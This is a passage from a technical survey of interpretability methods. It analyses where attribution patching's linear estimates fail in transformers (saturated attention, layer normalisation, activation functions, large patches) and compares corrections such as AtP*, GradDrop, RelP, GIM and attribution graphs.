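| Gradient times input | linearity in each component, and zero as the replacement | additivity | one ordinary run | no |
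| Attribution patching and EAP | linearity in each component or edge | additivity | two ordinary runs | no |
| IG along one component's path | enough steps | additivity | blends of one activation | no |
| Layer IG and conductance | additivity and enough steps | additivity | blends of many activations or of the inputs | yes, over a layer or a complete set of activations |
| EAP-IG and NAP-IG | additivity, plus either linearity or activations that change at an even rate | additivity | blends of the inputs | no |
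| Matryoshka Attribution | does not estimate them | nested best sets | runs with many partial patches | no |

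## Where the linear estimate fails inside a transformer

Much of a transformer is linear, including the residual stream and the maps that produce queries, keys and values. Nanda lists five nonlinear operations: the attention softmax, the product of attention weights and values, the activation functions of MLP neurons, layer normalisation, and the final softmax over the vocabulary. The final softmax has no effect when M is a logit difference. The product of attention weights and values causes an error only when a patch changes both.

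### Saturated attention

Let s_j be the score that a head gives position j before the softmax. If only the key at position t changes, only s_t changes. With c = log Σ exp(s_j), summed over the other positions, the weight on t is

w_t = exp(s_t) / (exp(s_t) + exp(c)) = σ(s_t − c),

where σ is the logistic sigmoid. The slope of this curve is w_t(1 − w_t). It is close to zero when the head gives position t almost all or almost none of its attention. In the table, scores are measured relative to c.

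| Score | Attention weight | Actual change | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 0 | 0.998 → 0.500 | −0.498 | −0.015 |
| 0 → 6 | 0.500 → 0.998 | +0.498 | +1.500 |
| −6 → 6 | 0.002 → 0.998 | +0.995 | +0.030 |
| −0.85 → 0.85 | 0.300 → 0.700 | +0.400 | +0.356 |

When the score falls from 6 to 0, the estimate is about 3% of the actual change. When the score rises from 0 to 6, the estimate is three times too large and would give an attention weight of 2, although weights cannot exceed 1. Both rows use the same pair of scores, so whether the estimate is too small or too large depends on which run receives the patch.

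Underestimates are worse than overestimates when the scores decide what to patch, so Nanda worries mainly about attention weights that start close to 0 or 1. He expects the method to handle a change from 0.3 to 0.7 well. The table's estimate for that change is 11% too small.

Adding the curvature term helps little because the sigmoid's second derivative is also tiny at 6. For the fall from 6 to 0, the term raises the estimated size of the change from 0.015 to only 0.059.

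Kramár and colleagues found this problem in Pythia-12B, using a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for its country. Beijing replaced Barcelona in the corrupted prompt. Many keys and queries ranked high among the components by exact effect but far down by attribution score, and patching many of these substantially changed an attention weight.

### Recomputing the attention weights

Their remedy is to compute the change in the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what follows. It is one of two corrections that turn attribution patching (AtP) into their improved method, AtP\*. For a query under noising, the procedure is:

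1. Combine the query from the corrupted run with the keys from the clean run, and apply the softmax.
2. Subtract the clean attention weights from the result.
3. Multiply each difference by the gradient of M with respect to that weight, and sum.

Suppose moving one unit of attention from the other tokens to position t raises M by 4. If a patch lowers the attention score for t from 6 to 0, the ordinary estimate of the change in M is −0.06 and the corrected estimate is −1.99. The corrected estimate is exact if M is linear in the attention weights.

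The correction takes more computation for a key than for a query because a key affects every query that can attend to it. For a prompt of T tokens, recomputing every row of attention weights for every key would take on the order of T³ operations. But patching one key changes only one score in each row, so the other weights keep the same proportions to one another. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the patch raises the first to 0.8, the other two halve to 0.15 and 0.05. The new weight on the patched key therefore determines the rest of the row, and the computation grows only as T². For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

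On the Barcelona prompt, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components. However, it changes only the scores of queries and keys. If an earlier head affects the output by changing a later head's query, the earlier head's score still depends on the ordinary gradient of the softmax. Zhang and Wang report that an early head in GPT-2 small, 4.11, has the seventh-largest exact effect on the indirect-object task, but attribution patching underestimates this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. They did not trace the error to a particular softmax, so saturation is only one possible cause. Correcting the scores of earlier components too requires changing the backward rule for the softmax.

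### Cancelling routes

When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small relative error in either one can make the gradient estimate miss the component. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 on the output and an indirect effect of −0.98 through later layers, so its total effect is 0.02. If the gradient gives the direct effect correctly but overstates the indirect one by 2%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.9996 = 0.0004, which is 50 times too small.

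Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, the second correction in AtP\*. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through one layer's output to zero. This is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its clean value, which removes every route that passes through it. The final score for a single prompt pair is

GradDrop score = (1/(L − 1)) Σ |score with layer ℓ dropped|,

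where the sum runs over all L layers. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the indirect effect in the example runs entirely through one later layer of a 12-layer model. Dropping that layer gives a score of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.0004. The GradDrop score is (1.00 + 0.004)/11, or about 0.091. This is more than four times the true effect of 0.02, but it makes the component much more likely to be chosen for exact patching. A component with only a direct effect keeps its original score.

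The ratio of a component's direct effect to its total effect gives some evidence of whether cancellation caused the linear estimate to miss it. Kramár and colleagues computed this ratio for the three neurons in Pythia-12B that the estimate missed most badly and that GradDrop recovered. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had any direct effect. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, overstating the indirect effect by 9% would bring the estimate to zero for the neuron with a ratio of 12.2, and overstating it by 23% would do so for the neuron with a ratio of 5.35. The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation can explain its low score only if the effects along its indirect paths opposed one another.

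GradDrop adds L backward passes per prompt pair, one for each layer. Reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2, because dropping a layer changes the gradients only at that layer and earlier ones. For Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, that is 18.5 backward passes, or about as much compute as 37 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues omit GradDrop from their proposed version of AtP\* for edges, since edge scores already separate routes whose effects cancel.

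A nonlinear response can also make the linear estimate too large. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the backup heads received large attribution scores even though patching them had little effect. He suggests that M changes steeply at the start of the patch and then returns to near its original value. Nanda considers the large scores useful because they draw attention to the backup heads, but they are wrong as estimates of the patching effect.

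### Tests on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues (2024) conducted the first systematic study of how well attribution patching finds important components. They tested four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One set of experiments scored each head's query, key, value and output at every position, and another scored every MLP neuron at every position.

They measured the number of forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest exact effects, for a range of K. This includes the passes used to compute the scores and those used to patch components exactly, in order of score, until all K have been found. A perfect ranking would need only K passes. The alternatives were:

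- **Iterative:** patch the components one at a time in random order. With many prompt pairs, use the effects measured so far to decide which components to finish first.
- **Subsampling:** patch random sets of components, and compare the average effect of the sets that contain a given component with that of the sets that do not.
- **Blocks:** patch fixed groups of components, then search the groups with the largest effects.
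- **Hierarchical:** arrange the groups in levels, and search from the largest groups down to single components.

Attribution patching clearly outperformed all four, and AtP\* found the most important components with even less compute. AtP\* needed less compute to find 90% of the top components than to find all of them, so a small minority of components accounted for the most compute-intensive part of the search.

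Subsampling, Blocks and Hierarchical use exact patching but assume that effects are additive, whereas attribution patching assumes linearity. Attribution patching's success does not show that linearity holds better than additivity, because the methods also differ in compute and sampling noise. Interactions between components bias subsampling. If components interact only in pairs and each random set includes each component with probability p, the bias in a component's estimate is p times the sum of its interactions with the others. Kramár and colleagues used p = 0.01 or 0.03 because larger values consistently performed worse. They also used random sets to statistically bound the effects of components that AtP\* misses.

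Matched prompts might make the task unusually easy, so attribution patching was also tested on two unrelated passages of text. It was only somewhat less effective on these than on matched prompts, which is encouraging, but the result comes from a single pair.

The benefit of GradDrop shrank when they averaged over many prompt pairs. Besides the indirect-object dataset, they used 100 pairs from a task in which the model chooses between "a" and "an". Cancellation depends on the particular pair, so a component hidden on one pair often receives a larger score on another. Their recommendations reflect this:

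| Components | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention queries, keys, values and outputs | AtP\* | attribution patching with recomputed attention weights |
| MLP neurons | AtP\* | plain attribution patching |

These experiments test the ranking of the estimated effects, not their size. On the indirect-object task, AtP\* did notably worse under denoising than under noising, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. One possible reason is that denoising takes its gradient in the corrupted run, where different attention weights may be saturated.

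### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation discards the length of the residual stream, so the gradient contains no information about the effect of shrinking the whole stream. Let r be the final residual stream at the last token. The normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries of r and divides by √(v + ε), where v is their variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

If ε were zero, multiplying r by any positive number c would multiply the numerator and the denominator equally, and the output would not change. Therefore M(cr) = M(r). Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

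r·∇M(r) = 0.

Gradient times input, summed over the final residual stream, is therefore zero whatever the model predicts. With a non-zero ε, the sum is

r·∇M(r) = [ε/(v + ε)] · (n·∇M(n)),

where n is the normalised vector and M(n) is the metric as a function of n. For GPT-2, ε is 10⁻⁵, so with a variance of 1 the first factor is about 0.00001.

Setting the whole stream to zero would erase the prediction, so the true effect can be large. The metric M stays almost constant as r shrinks, then changes abruptly near zero. If M is linear in n and the variance starts at 1, about 95% of the change happens in the last 1% of the path. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would need sample points very close to zero to capture this change.

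The residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so the same result applies to their direct contributions. If we multiply each component's output by the gradient at the final residual stream, the products sum to approximately zero. Contributions that support the answer and contributions that oppose it therefore nearly cancel, even when the logit difference is large.

With a matched prompt, the replacement r′ is usually not zero, but the gradient still ignores any part of the patch that is parallel to r. Nanda argues that this matters little for small components, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and the gradient treats the divisor as constant for a perpendicular change. This argument does not extend to patching a whole residual stream. Nanda had expected the estimate for that patch to be almost perfect near the final layer, where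 little computation remains, but found that it was poor.

As a remedy, he suggests freezing the divisor at its value in the run that receives the patch. Kramár and colleagues analysed this with a simplified model that only divides a vector by its length. The table uses their formulas to give the distance between the estimated and true outputs for a starting vector of length 1.

| Replacement vector | Error with the ordinary gradient | Error with a frozen divisor |
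|---|---|---|
| Same length, rotated by 10° | 0.015 | 0 |
| Same length, rotated by 60° | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same direction, 20% longer | 0 | 0.2 |
| Perpendicular change of length 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Freezing the normalization divisor is exact when the original and patched vectors have the same length, and it introduces an error when the patch changes the length. Nanda expects the lengths to be roughly equal for whole residual streams. Kramár and colleagues conclude that freezing will probably help with large patches to the residual stream but not with the small components in their experiments. They did not test this in a language model.

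### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

If normalisation were the main reason for poor estimates on the residual stream, removing it should make them much better. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this with versions of GPT-2 in which they replaced the normalisation divisors with fixed numbers, one at a time, during fine-tuning. For GPT-2 small, the final loss on held-out text was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a control model that was fine-tuned for the same amount but kept its normalisation.

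Attribution patching was no more accurate without normalisation in a test on 480 indirect-object prompts. The test compared it with activation patching on the residual stream before each layer, using two fine-tuned models, one with normalisation and one without. For each layer, the absolute errors were summed over token positions and the totals compared between the models. The average improvement without normalisation was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so the errors were slightly larger without normalisation, but the difference is small relative to the variation between layers.

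Removing normalisation did fix a simpler estimate, direct logit attribution. This method estimates a component's direct effect by multiplying its output by the map to the logits, with the final normalisation's divisor frozen. Its average error was 49% of the average effect in the original GPT-2 small, 58% in the control and zero in the model without normalisation. The final normalisation is the only nonlinear step on the direct route from a component to the logits. A patch to the residual stream before a layer also passes through attention and MLPs, and Baroni and colleagues conclude that these other nonlinearities probably limit attribution patching.

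This is good evidence against normalisation as the main cause across the network, but it does not rule out Nanda's explanation for the last few layers. He expected normalisation to matter most there, and an average over layers could hide an improvement in those few. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the rest of the model behaves. The study did not test whether his remedy, a frozen divisor, works in the original GPT-2.

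### Neurons before and after the activation function

An MLP neuron can saturate in the same way as attention. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, a smooth activation function that is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. Suppose a patch changes a neuron's input from −3 to 2. Its output rises by 1.96, but the slope at −3 is −0.012, so the first-order estimate is a fall of 0.06.

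Scoring the output instead avoids this error, as with the ReLU neuron described earlier, because the difference between the two outputs is exactly 1.96. The exact patching effect is the same either way, so Kramár and colleagues score neurons after the activation function.

Results from Zhang and Wang support this choice. When they added the curvature term to the first-order estimate, the error for the five components with the largest effects fell by 56–67% for neurons patched before the activation function and by only 2–7% for neurons patched after it. This suggests that the activation function causes much of the second-order error for neurons patched before it. The small improvement for neurons patched after it does not show that those estimates were accurate, since higher-order terms could account for the remaining error.

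This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Wang's broader claim that most of the error comes from later parts of the network. For a neuron with input z, output a = f(z) and downstream metric M(a), the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = f″(z) M′(a) + f′(z)² M″(a).

The first term comes from the neuron's activation function and the second from the computation after it. Zhang and Wang compared the full second derivative with f″(z) alone. Across three model families, they found that the full value was 2 to 66 times larger and that the correlation between the two was only 0.04. But the first term is f″(z) multiplied by M′(a), which varies from neuron to neuron, so the low correlation does not show that the first term is unimportant.

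Zhang and Wang also argue that AtP\* is inadequate because it corrects only local nonlinearities. AtP\* does leave the curvature of later layers uncorrected, but its attention correction recomputes the softmax exactly and multiplies the result by the downstream gradient. The failure of f″(z) as a correction for neurons is therefore little evidence against AtP\*. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their main comparison because it works with different components.

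Edges that end at an MLP need a separate correction, because their scores depend on the gradient at the MLP's input. Kramár and colleagues propose estimating how much the edge changes each neuron's input, recomputing the neuron's output, and using the gradient at that output. This adds little computation when each neuron is a separate component, but much more when a whole MLP layer is one component, because every edge into the layer then requires recomputing all its neurons.

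### Large patches

In Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small, the accuracy of attribution patching depended heavily on the size of the patch. On the indirect-object task, it agreed well with activation patching for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns. It also agreed well for the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers, except the first MLP layer, but agreed poorly for the residual stream.

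Differences in models, prompts and methods of comparison may explain why the good results for queries and keys seem to conflict with the misses in Pythia-12B. Nanda mainly looked at overall agreement in a scatter plot, where a few missed components may not stand out. Kramár and colleagues looked specifically for components with large effects and low scores.

Nanda measures size relative to the rest of the residual stream. A single head usually changes a small part of it, whereas a whole-stream patch replaces everything at that position. The first MLP layer's output is also large relative to the stream, which contains little else at that point. The estimate also fails at this layer, he suggests, because in GPT-2 small the layer acts much like an extension of the token embedding. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so the model need not behave smoothly between two of them.

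Patching even one head can change its output too much for a local approximation to be accurate. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five most important heads as a percentage of the range of exact effects. On the indirect-object task, adding the curvature term reduced this error from 18.1% to 12.0% in GPT-2 small but increased it from 22.3% to 47.5% in Pythia-410M. The Pythia patches were too large for a second-order Taylor expansion to describe the metric well. When Zhang and Wang divided each patch into five smaller steps and recomputed the gradient and curvature at each one, the error fell to 18.0%.

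Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that replacing the residual stream at every position of one layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, provided that the two prompts have the same length and aligned positions. Running the model on each prompt without patching therefore gives the patch's exact effect. The attribution scores for that layer's positions add up to an estimate of this effect, so comparing their sum with the exact value gives the sum's error without another pass through the model.

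Replacing the residual stream at only some positions requires a patched run, and its effect can exceed that of replacing the whole prompt. In a sentiment task on Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the states at the adjective and verb positions. This produced 120% of the effect of replacing the whole prompt at one layer and 122% at the next.

Exact patching of such large components is still practical on a short prompt. In GPT-2 small, patching the residual stream before each layer at each of 15 positions takes 180 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary activation patching for whole layers when the number of passes is manageable. For long prompts, they suggest Blocks if there is a single prompt pair and subsampling if there are many, because neither method relies on a gradient.

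## Changing the backward pass: relevance propagation and frozen nonlinearities

Attribution patching goes wrong at particular operations, such as a saturated softmax or a normalisation whose output doesn't depend on the length of its input vector. A backward rule determines how a score passes back through an operation, and the ordinary gradient is one such rule. A researcher can replace the gradient with a different rule at the operations that cause errors and leave the rest of the method unchanged, so it still takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. Arora and colleagues describe three methods, AttnLRP, RelP and GIM, as gradient times input with manual changes to the backward pass.

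### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to explain image classifiers. LRP starts with the output M and divides it among the inputs to the last layer. It then divides each share among the inputs to the previous layer, and continues back to the layer of interest. An activation's share is its relevance, R.

Take a linear layer with outputs z_j = Σ a_i W_ij + b_j. The basic rule, or 0-rule, divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributes:

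R_i = Σ_j (a_i W_ij / z_j) R_j.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes the ε-rule as a common choice for linear layers. The rule adds a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the shares from becoming huge when contributions nearly cancel.

If we write each relevance as an activation times a coefficient, R_i = a_i ρ_i and R_j = z_j ρ_j, the 0-rule becomes ρ_i = Σ_j W_ij ρ_j, which is the chain rule for a linear layer. At a ReLU, LRP passes relevance through unchanged, which multiplies the coefficient by ReLU(z)/z. This ratio is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, the same as the ReLU's slope. The coefficient of M is 1, so in a network of linear layers and ReLUs every ρ_i equals ∂M/∂a_i, and relevance equals gradient times input.

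The result depends on how the rule treats biases. Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and a bias of −1, so z = 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, and suppose M = z. Gradient times input gives 6 and −2. The 0-rule gives the same scores if its denominator includes the bias, but it also assigns −1 to the bias, so the input scores sum to 4 instead of 3. Some versions leave the bias out of the denominator, which gives 4.5 and −1.5. These scores sum to 3 but don't match gradient times input. When all biases are zero, the two versions agree, and their scores match gradient times input and sum to the output.

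### DeepLIFT and finite differences

The equivalence no longer holds for curved functions such as GELU. LRP usually multiplies the coefficient by f(z)/z, whereas backpropagation multiplies it by f′(z). Because GELU is zero at zero, f(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2017, generalises this to any reference run. If a neuron's input is z in one run and z′ in the other, its basic rule uses the average slope between them:

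[f(z′) − f(z)] / (z′ − z).

This becomes the gradient as z′ approaches z, and LRP's f(z)/z when z′ = 0. The table applies all three to one GELU neuron.

| Change in input | Gradient | LRP | DeepLIFT with the second run as reference | Exact change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 0 | −2.17 | −1.95 | −1.95 | −1.95 |
| 2 → −3 | −5.43 | −4.89 | −1.96 | −1.96 |
| −3 → 2 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

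LRP's rule is exact when the patch sets the neuron's input to zero. For other patches, its error can be nearly as large as the gradient's because it uses information from only one run.

DeepLIFT uses both runs, but its scores still differ from single-patch effects. Each slope is an average over the full change between runs, whereas a single patch moves later neurons only part of the way. In an earlier example, two senders each add 1 to the input of a component that squares it, taking the input from 1 to 3. Patching one sender raises M by 3, and the gradient estimates 2. DeepLIFT's slope is (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so each sender scores 4. The scores sum to the joint effect of 8, as IG scores along a joint path would.

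### Rules for transformer operations

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation as the two places in a transformer where gradient times input scores stop summing to the output. At the final normalisation, they sum to almost zero, as shown earlier. To fix this, the paper treats the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor as constants in the backward pass, which makes both operations linear.

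AttnLRP, introduced by Achtibat and colleagues in 2024, keeps the route through the attention weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that its softmax rule is gradient times input with the ordinary derivative. For attention scores s_i and weights w_i, the rule is

R(s_i) = s_i [R(w_i) − w_i Σ_j R(w_j)].

AttnLRP therefore changes how relevance passes through products, normalisations and activation functions, and leaves the softmax and the linear layers alone.

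Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, assembled a similar set of rules for estimating patching effects.

| Operation | Ordinary gradient | RelP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | differentiates the divisor | holds the divisor constant | holds the divisor constant |
| GELU or SiLU | f′(z) | f(z)/z | f(z)/z |
| Product uv | v for u, u for v | half of each, in gated MLPs | half of each, also in attention |
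| Attention softmax | ordinary derivative | ordinary derivative in the experiments; constant weights as an option | ordinary derivative |

The half-rule for products also has a zero baseline built in. For a change in both factors,

u′v′ − uv = ½(v + v′)(u′ − u) + ½(u + u′)(v′ − v).

Setting u′ = v′ = 0 leaves coefficients of ½v and ½u. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) illustrates the rule with a query 4X and a key 5X, whose product is 20X². At X = 3 the product is 180. Setting X to zero removes all 180, but the gradient-based estimate of the change is 360. Halving the gradient gives the correct value of 180.

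With a matched prompt, halving can make the estimate less accurate. If X = 2 in the corrupted run, the product falls by 100, while the gradient gives an estimate of 120 and the half-rule gives 60. In this example, the half-rule is more accurate than the gradient only if the patch reduces X to less than half its original value.

### RelP: attribution patching with a different coefficient

RelP keeps the patch direction from attribution patching and replaces the gradient with LRP's coefficient:

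attribution patching: δ·∇M(a)

RelP: δ·ρ(a).

The coefficient ρ is the exact gradient of a different function, in which some factors stay fixed at their values in the unpatched run. For very small patches, the true gradient is therefore at least as accurate as ρ, and RelP can be more accurate only for larger patches.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 indirect-object prompt pairs that swap the two names. They patched the residual stream and the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers. The table gives each method's correlation with the exact effects, with attribution patching first.

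| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.979 → 0.962 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.671 → 0.884 | 0.961 → 0.982 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.461 → 0.965 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.728 → 0.898 | 0.981 → 0.986 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.695 → 0.874 | 0.879 → 0.903 |
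| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.684 → 0.922 | 0.933 → 0.965 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 | 0.395 → 0.569 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.942 → 0.956 |

RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 cases. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where patches are large. They were small for attention outputs in most models, partly because attribution patching already did well there. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations were at most 0.622.

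Correlation ignores the overall size of the scores, so RelP could be wrong by a constant factor and still reach 0.99. A few extreme points can also dominate the correlation. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching does badly on the first MLP layer, which may largely explain why its correlation is only 0.195. Even so, improvements this large across several model families are good evidence that RelP estimates whole-layer effects better than attribution patching on this task. The experiment doesn't cover single heads or neurons, where researchers most need an approximation.

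For GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP differs from attribution patching in only two operations: the normalisation divisor and the activation function. The paper doesn't test them separately, so either could be responsible for the improvement. The results are consistent with Nanda's earlier suggestion that freezing the divisor would improve estimates for the residual stream. But Baroni and colleagues found no improvement when they removed normalisation from a fine-tuned GPT-2, which makes the activation function at least as plausible an explanation.

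### Propagating a target without a second prompt

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, apply similar rules without a corrupted prompt. They start with the vector that maps the final residual stream to the logit of the target token. A single backward pass carries this vector through the network:

1. Through a head's values, with the attention weights held constant.
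2. Through its queries and keys, with AttnLRP's softmax rule.
3. Through both inputs of each gated MLP neuron, with f(z)/z in place of the activation function's derivative.

The method weights the routes so that the weights sum to one, which stops the vector from growing at every layer. The values get ½, the queries and keys get ¼ each, and the two MLP inputs get ½ each. A head's score is the dot product of its output with the vector that reaches it. This has the same form as gradient times input, including the implied zero baseline.

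Jantsch and colleagues compared these scores with exact patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 indirect-object prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among the heads with a real causal effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always matched.

The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this to roughly 900 heads whose effects are close to zero, so small errors change their order. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the figure of 0.905 covers only the remaining heads, which were selected using the effects the method is meant to predict. Someone using the method would not know in advance which heads those are. The comparison also leaves out attribution patching, so it doesn't establish that the new rules are more accurate than the gradient on these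 heads.

Targeting a single logit also misses the contribution a head makes by lowering the logit of a rival name. Using a logit difference as the target would include this effect.

### How softmax hides redundant positions

Edin and colleagues' GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) changes the backward-pass rule for the softmax to address a form of self-repair within a single attention head. Attention weights sum to one, so lowering one position's score raises the weights on the others. If another position carries the same information, the head's output hardly changes.

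Let g_j be the derivative of M with respect to the attention weight w_j. Changing the score s_j affects every weight in the row, and adding up the effects gives

∂M/∂s_j = w_j Σ_k w_k (g_j − g_k).

The gradient depends on how g differs between positions. If g is the same at every position with substantial weight, only the terms for positions with very small weights remain, so the gradient almost vanishes. This happens even if M depends strongly on the information at the heavily weighted positions.

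Suppose a head has scores of 5, 5 and 0, and M is the total weight on the first two positions, which is 0.997. Lowering the first score to 0 reduces M by only 0.003, but lowering both reduces it by 0.330. This is an OR gate like the one described earlier. The gradient with respect to each score is small, which is accurate for a change to one score but a poor estimate of the effect of changing both.

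GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

- **Softmax:** it recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature, which divides the scores by T before the softmax, and uses the derivative at those flatter weights. Edin and colleagues set T = 2.
- **Normalisation:** it holds the divisor constant, as RelP does.
- **Products:** it halves the gradient where queries meet keys, where attention weights meet values, and in gated MLPs, as AttnLRP does.

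In the example, T = 2 raises the weight on the third position from 0.003 to 0.039. The product w₁w₃, which sets the gradient for the first score, grows from 0.0017 to 0.019. The score no longer vanishes, and the sum for the two positions moves closer to the joint effect. But the temperature is chosen empirically, and the sum is not guaranteed to equal the joint effect.

Edin and colleagues found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases of this kind of self-repair per input, depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2 1B, lowering the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of lowering each alone, and GIM's softmax rule approximated the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did. They chose these cases by looking for positions with similar values of g, so the comparison confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how much it matters for a typical head.

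GIM's own ablation suggests that the softmax rule contributes the least. Each variant of the method ranked input tokens by how much the model's answer depended on them, and was scored by how much the answer's probability fell when the top-ranked tokens were removed. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the softmax rule, 0.37 without the frozen divisor and 0.09 without the halved products. Most of the gain in that case came from the last two rules, which GIM shares with earlier methods.

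### Better circuits, worse estimates for single heads

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on circuits by using it to compute the gradient in EAP. Their main measure is the circuit's logit difference as a fraction of the full model's, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. Across eleven combinations of model and task, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for ordinary EAP and 1.56 for the integrated-gradients version, which interpolates the input embeddings. On a second measure, which penalises deviation from the full model in either direction, GIM was only comparable to the integrated-gradients version.

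Zhang and Wang, by contrast, found that GIM was significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, by their measure of error on the five most important heads. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the error was 18.1% with attribution patching and 54.7% with GIM. The exception was the greater-than task in the same model, where GIM reduced the error from 44.1% to 41.4%.

Both results can hold because the tests behind them reward different things. For example, the metric M = a + b − ab + 0.1c combines an OR gate with one small independent term, and the patch changes every activation from 1 to 0. The second row of scores splits the OR gate's joint effect between its two inputs, as GIM aims to do for attention scores.

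| Score | a | b | c | M if only the top component stays clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact single patches and attribution patching | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Joint effect, shared equally | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

The full model has M = 1.1. Attribution patching estimates the single-patch effects without error here, yet the best single-component circuit selected using its scores loses almost all of the behaviour. Selecting by the shared scores gives a much better circuit, even though they misestimate the single-patch effects of a and b.

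The distinction that matters in this conflict is between the effect of one patch and the value of a component within a set. Zhang and Wang instead attribute the conflict to GIM targeting edges while they test heads. That difference alone wouldn't produce it, since the signed scores of a head's outgoing edges add up to the head's score.

Halving the products adds to the error on single heads. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving assumes both factors depend equally on the patched component. If a head changes only the values that a later head reads, the ordinary gradient through that product is already correct, and GIM halves it. An effect that passes through the values of two later heads shrinks to a quarter. Scores shrink more for components with longer routes to the output, so halving can also change the ranking. This could help explain why GIM also recovered fewer of the top heads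 in 17 of Zhang and Wang's 18 comparisons.

However, in a separate comparison they ran on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, GIM lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. They also describe their implementation of GIM only as a change to the softmax that removes a term from the gradient, without mentioning a temperature or the other two rules. The 12 losses are strong evidence against using their version to estimate single-head effects, but weaker evidence about the full method.

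Edin and colleagues accept that the right target depends on the causal question. Their method, GIM, relies on the assumption that a change early in the network always affects all the redundant attention scores together. They call their solution naive because this assumption may be false for some inputs.

### Attribution graphs

Freezing enough of the network makes the linear estimate exact. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this in *Circuit Tracing* to build attribution graphs, which map how learned features influence one another and the output on one prompt. They replace the MLP layers with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce MLP outputs from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values on that prompt.

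Information then travels from one feature to another only through linear operations. Let h_t be the input to feature t's activation function and a_s the activation of an earlier feature s. Then

h_t = Σ_s a_s v_st + constant,

where v_st combines the direction that s writes, the frozen attention and normalisation along the way, and the direction that t reads. A backward pass from h_t that stops at the other features gives v_st as the gradient with respect to a_s. The score for the edge is a_s v_st, which is gradient times input. It equals the exact amount by which h_t falls when s is set to zero and the other features stay fixed. There is no curvature and no interaction between sources, so these direct effects also add up.

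The attribution is exact only up to the next activation function. Suppose two features each contribute 3 to h_t, the constant is −4, and feature t is active only when h_t is positive. With both features present, t's activation is 2. Removing either one lowers h_t to −1 and switches t off, so removing both has the same effect on everything after t as removing one. A researcher who follows a path through several features faces the same nonlinearities as before.

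Exact scores for the replacement model also leave three claims about the original model unproved.

The first assumption is that the attention pattern would stay the same. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, four heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend. A graph computed with frozen attention can show the name being copied to the output, but it has no edge for the four heads' influence on which name is copied. Freezing the normalisation scales similarly hides any effect that a component has by changing the norm of the residual stream.

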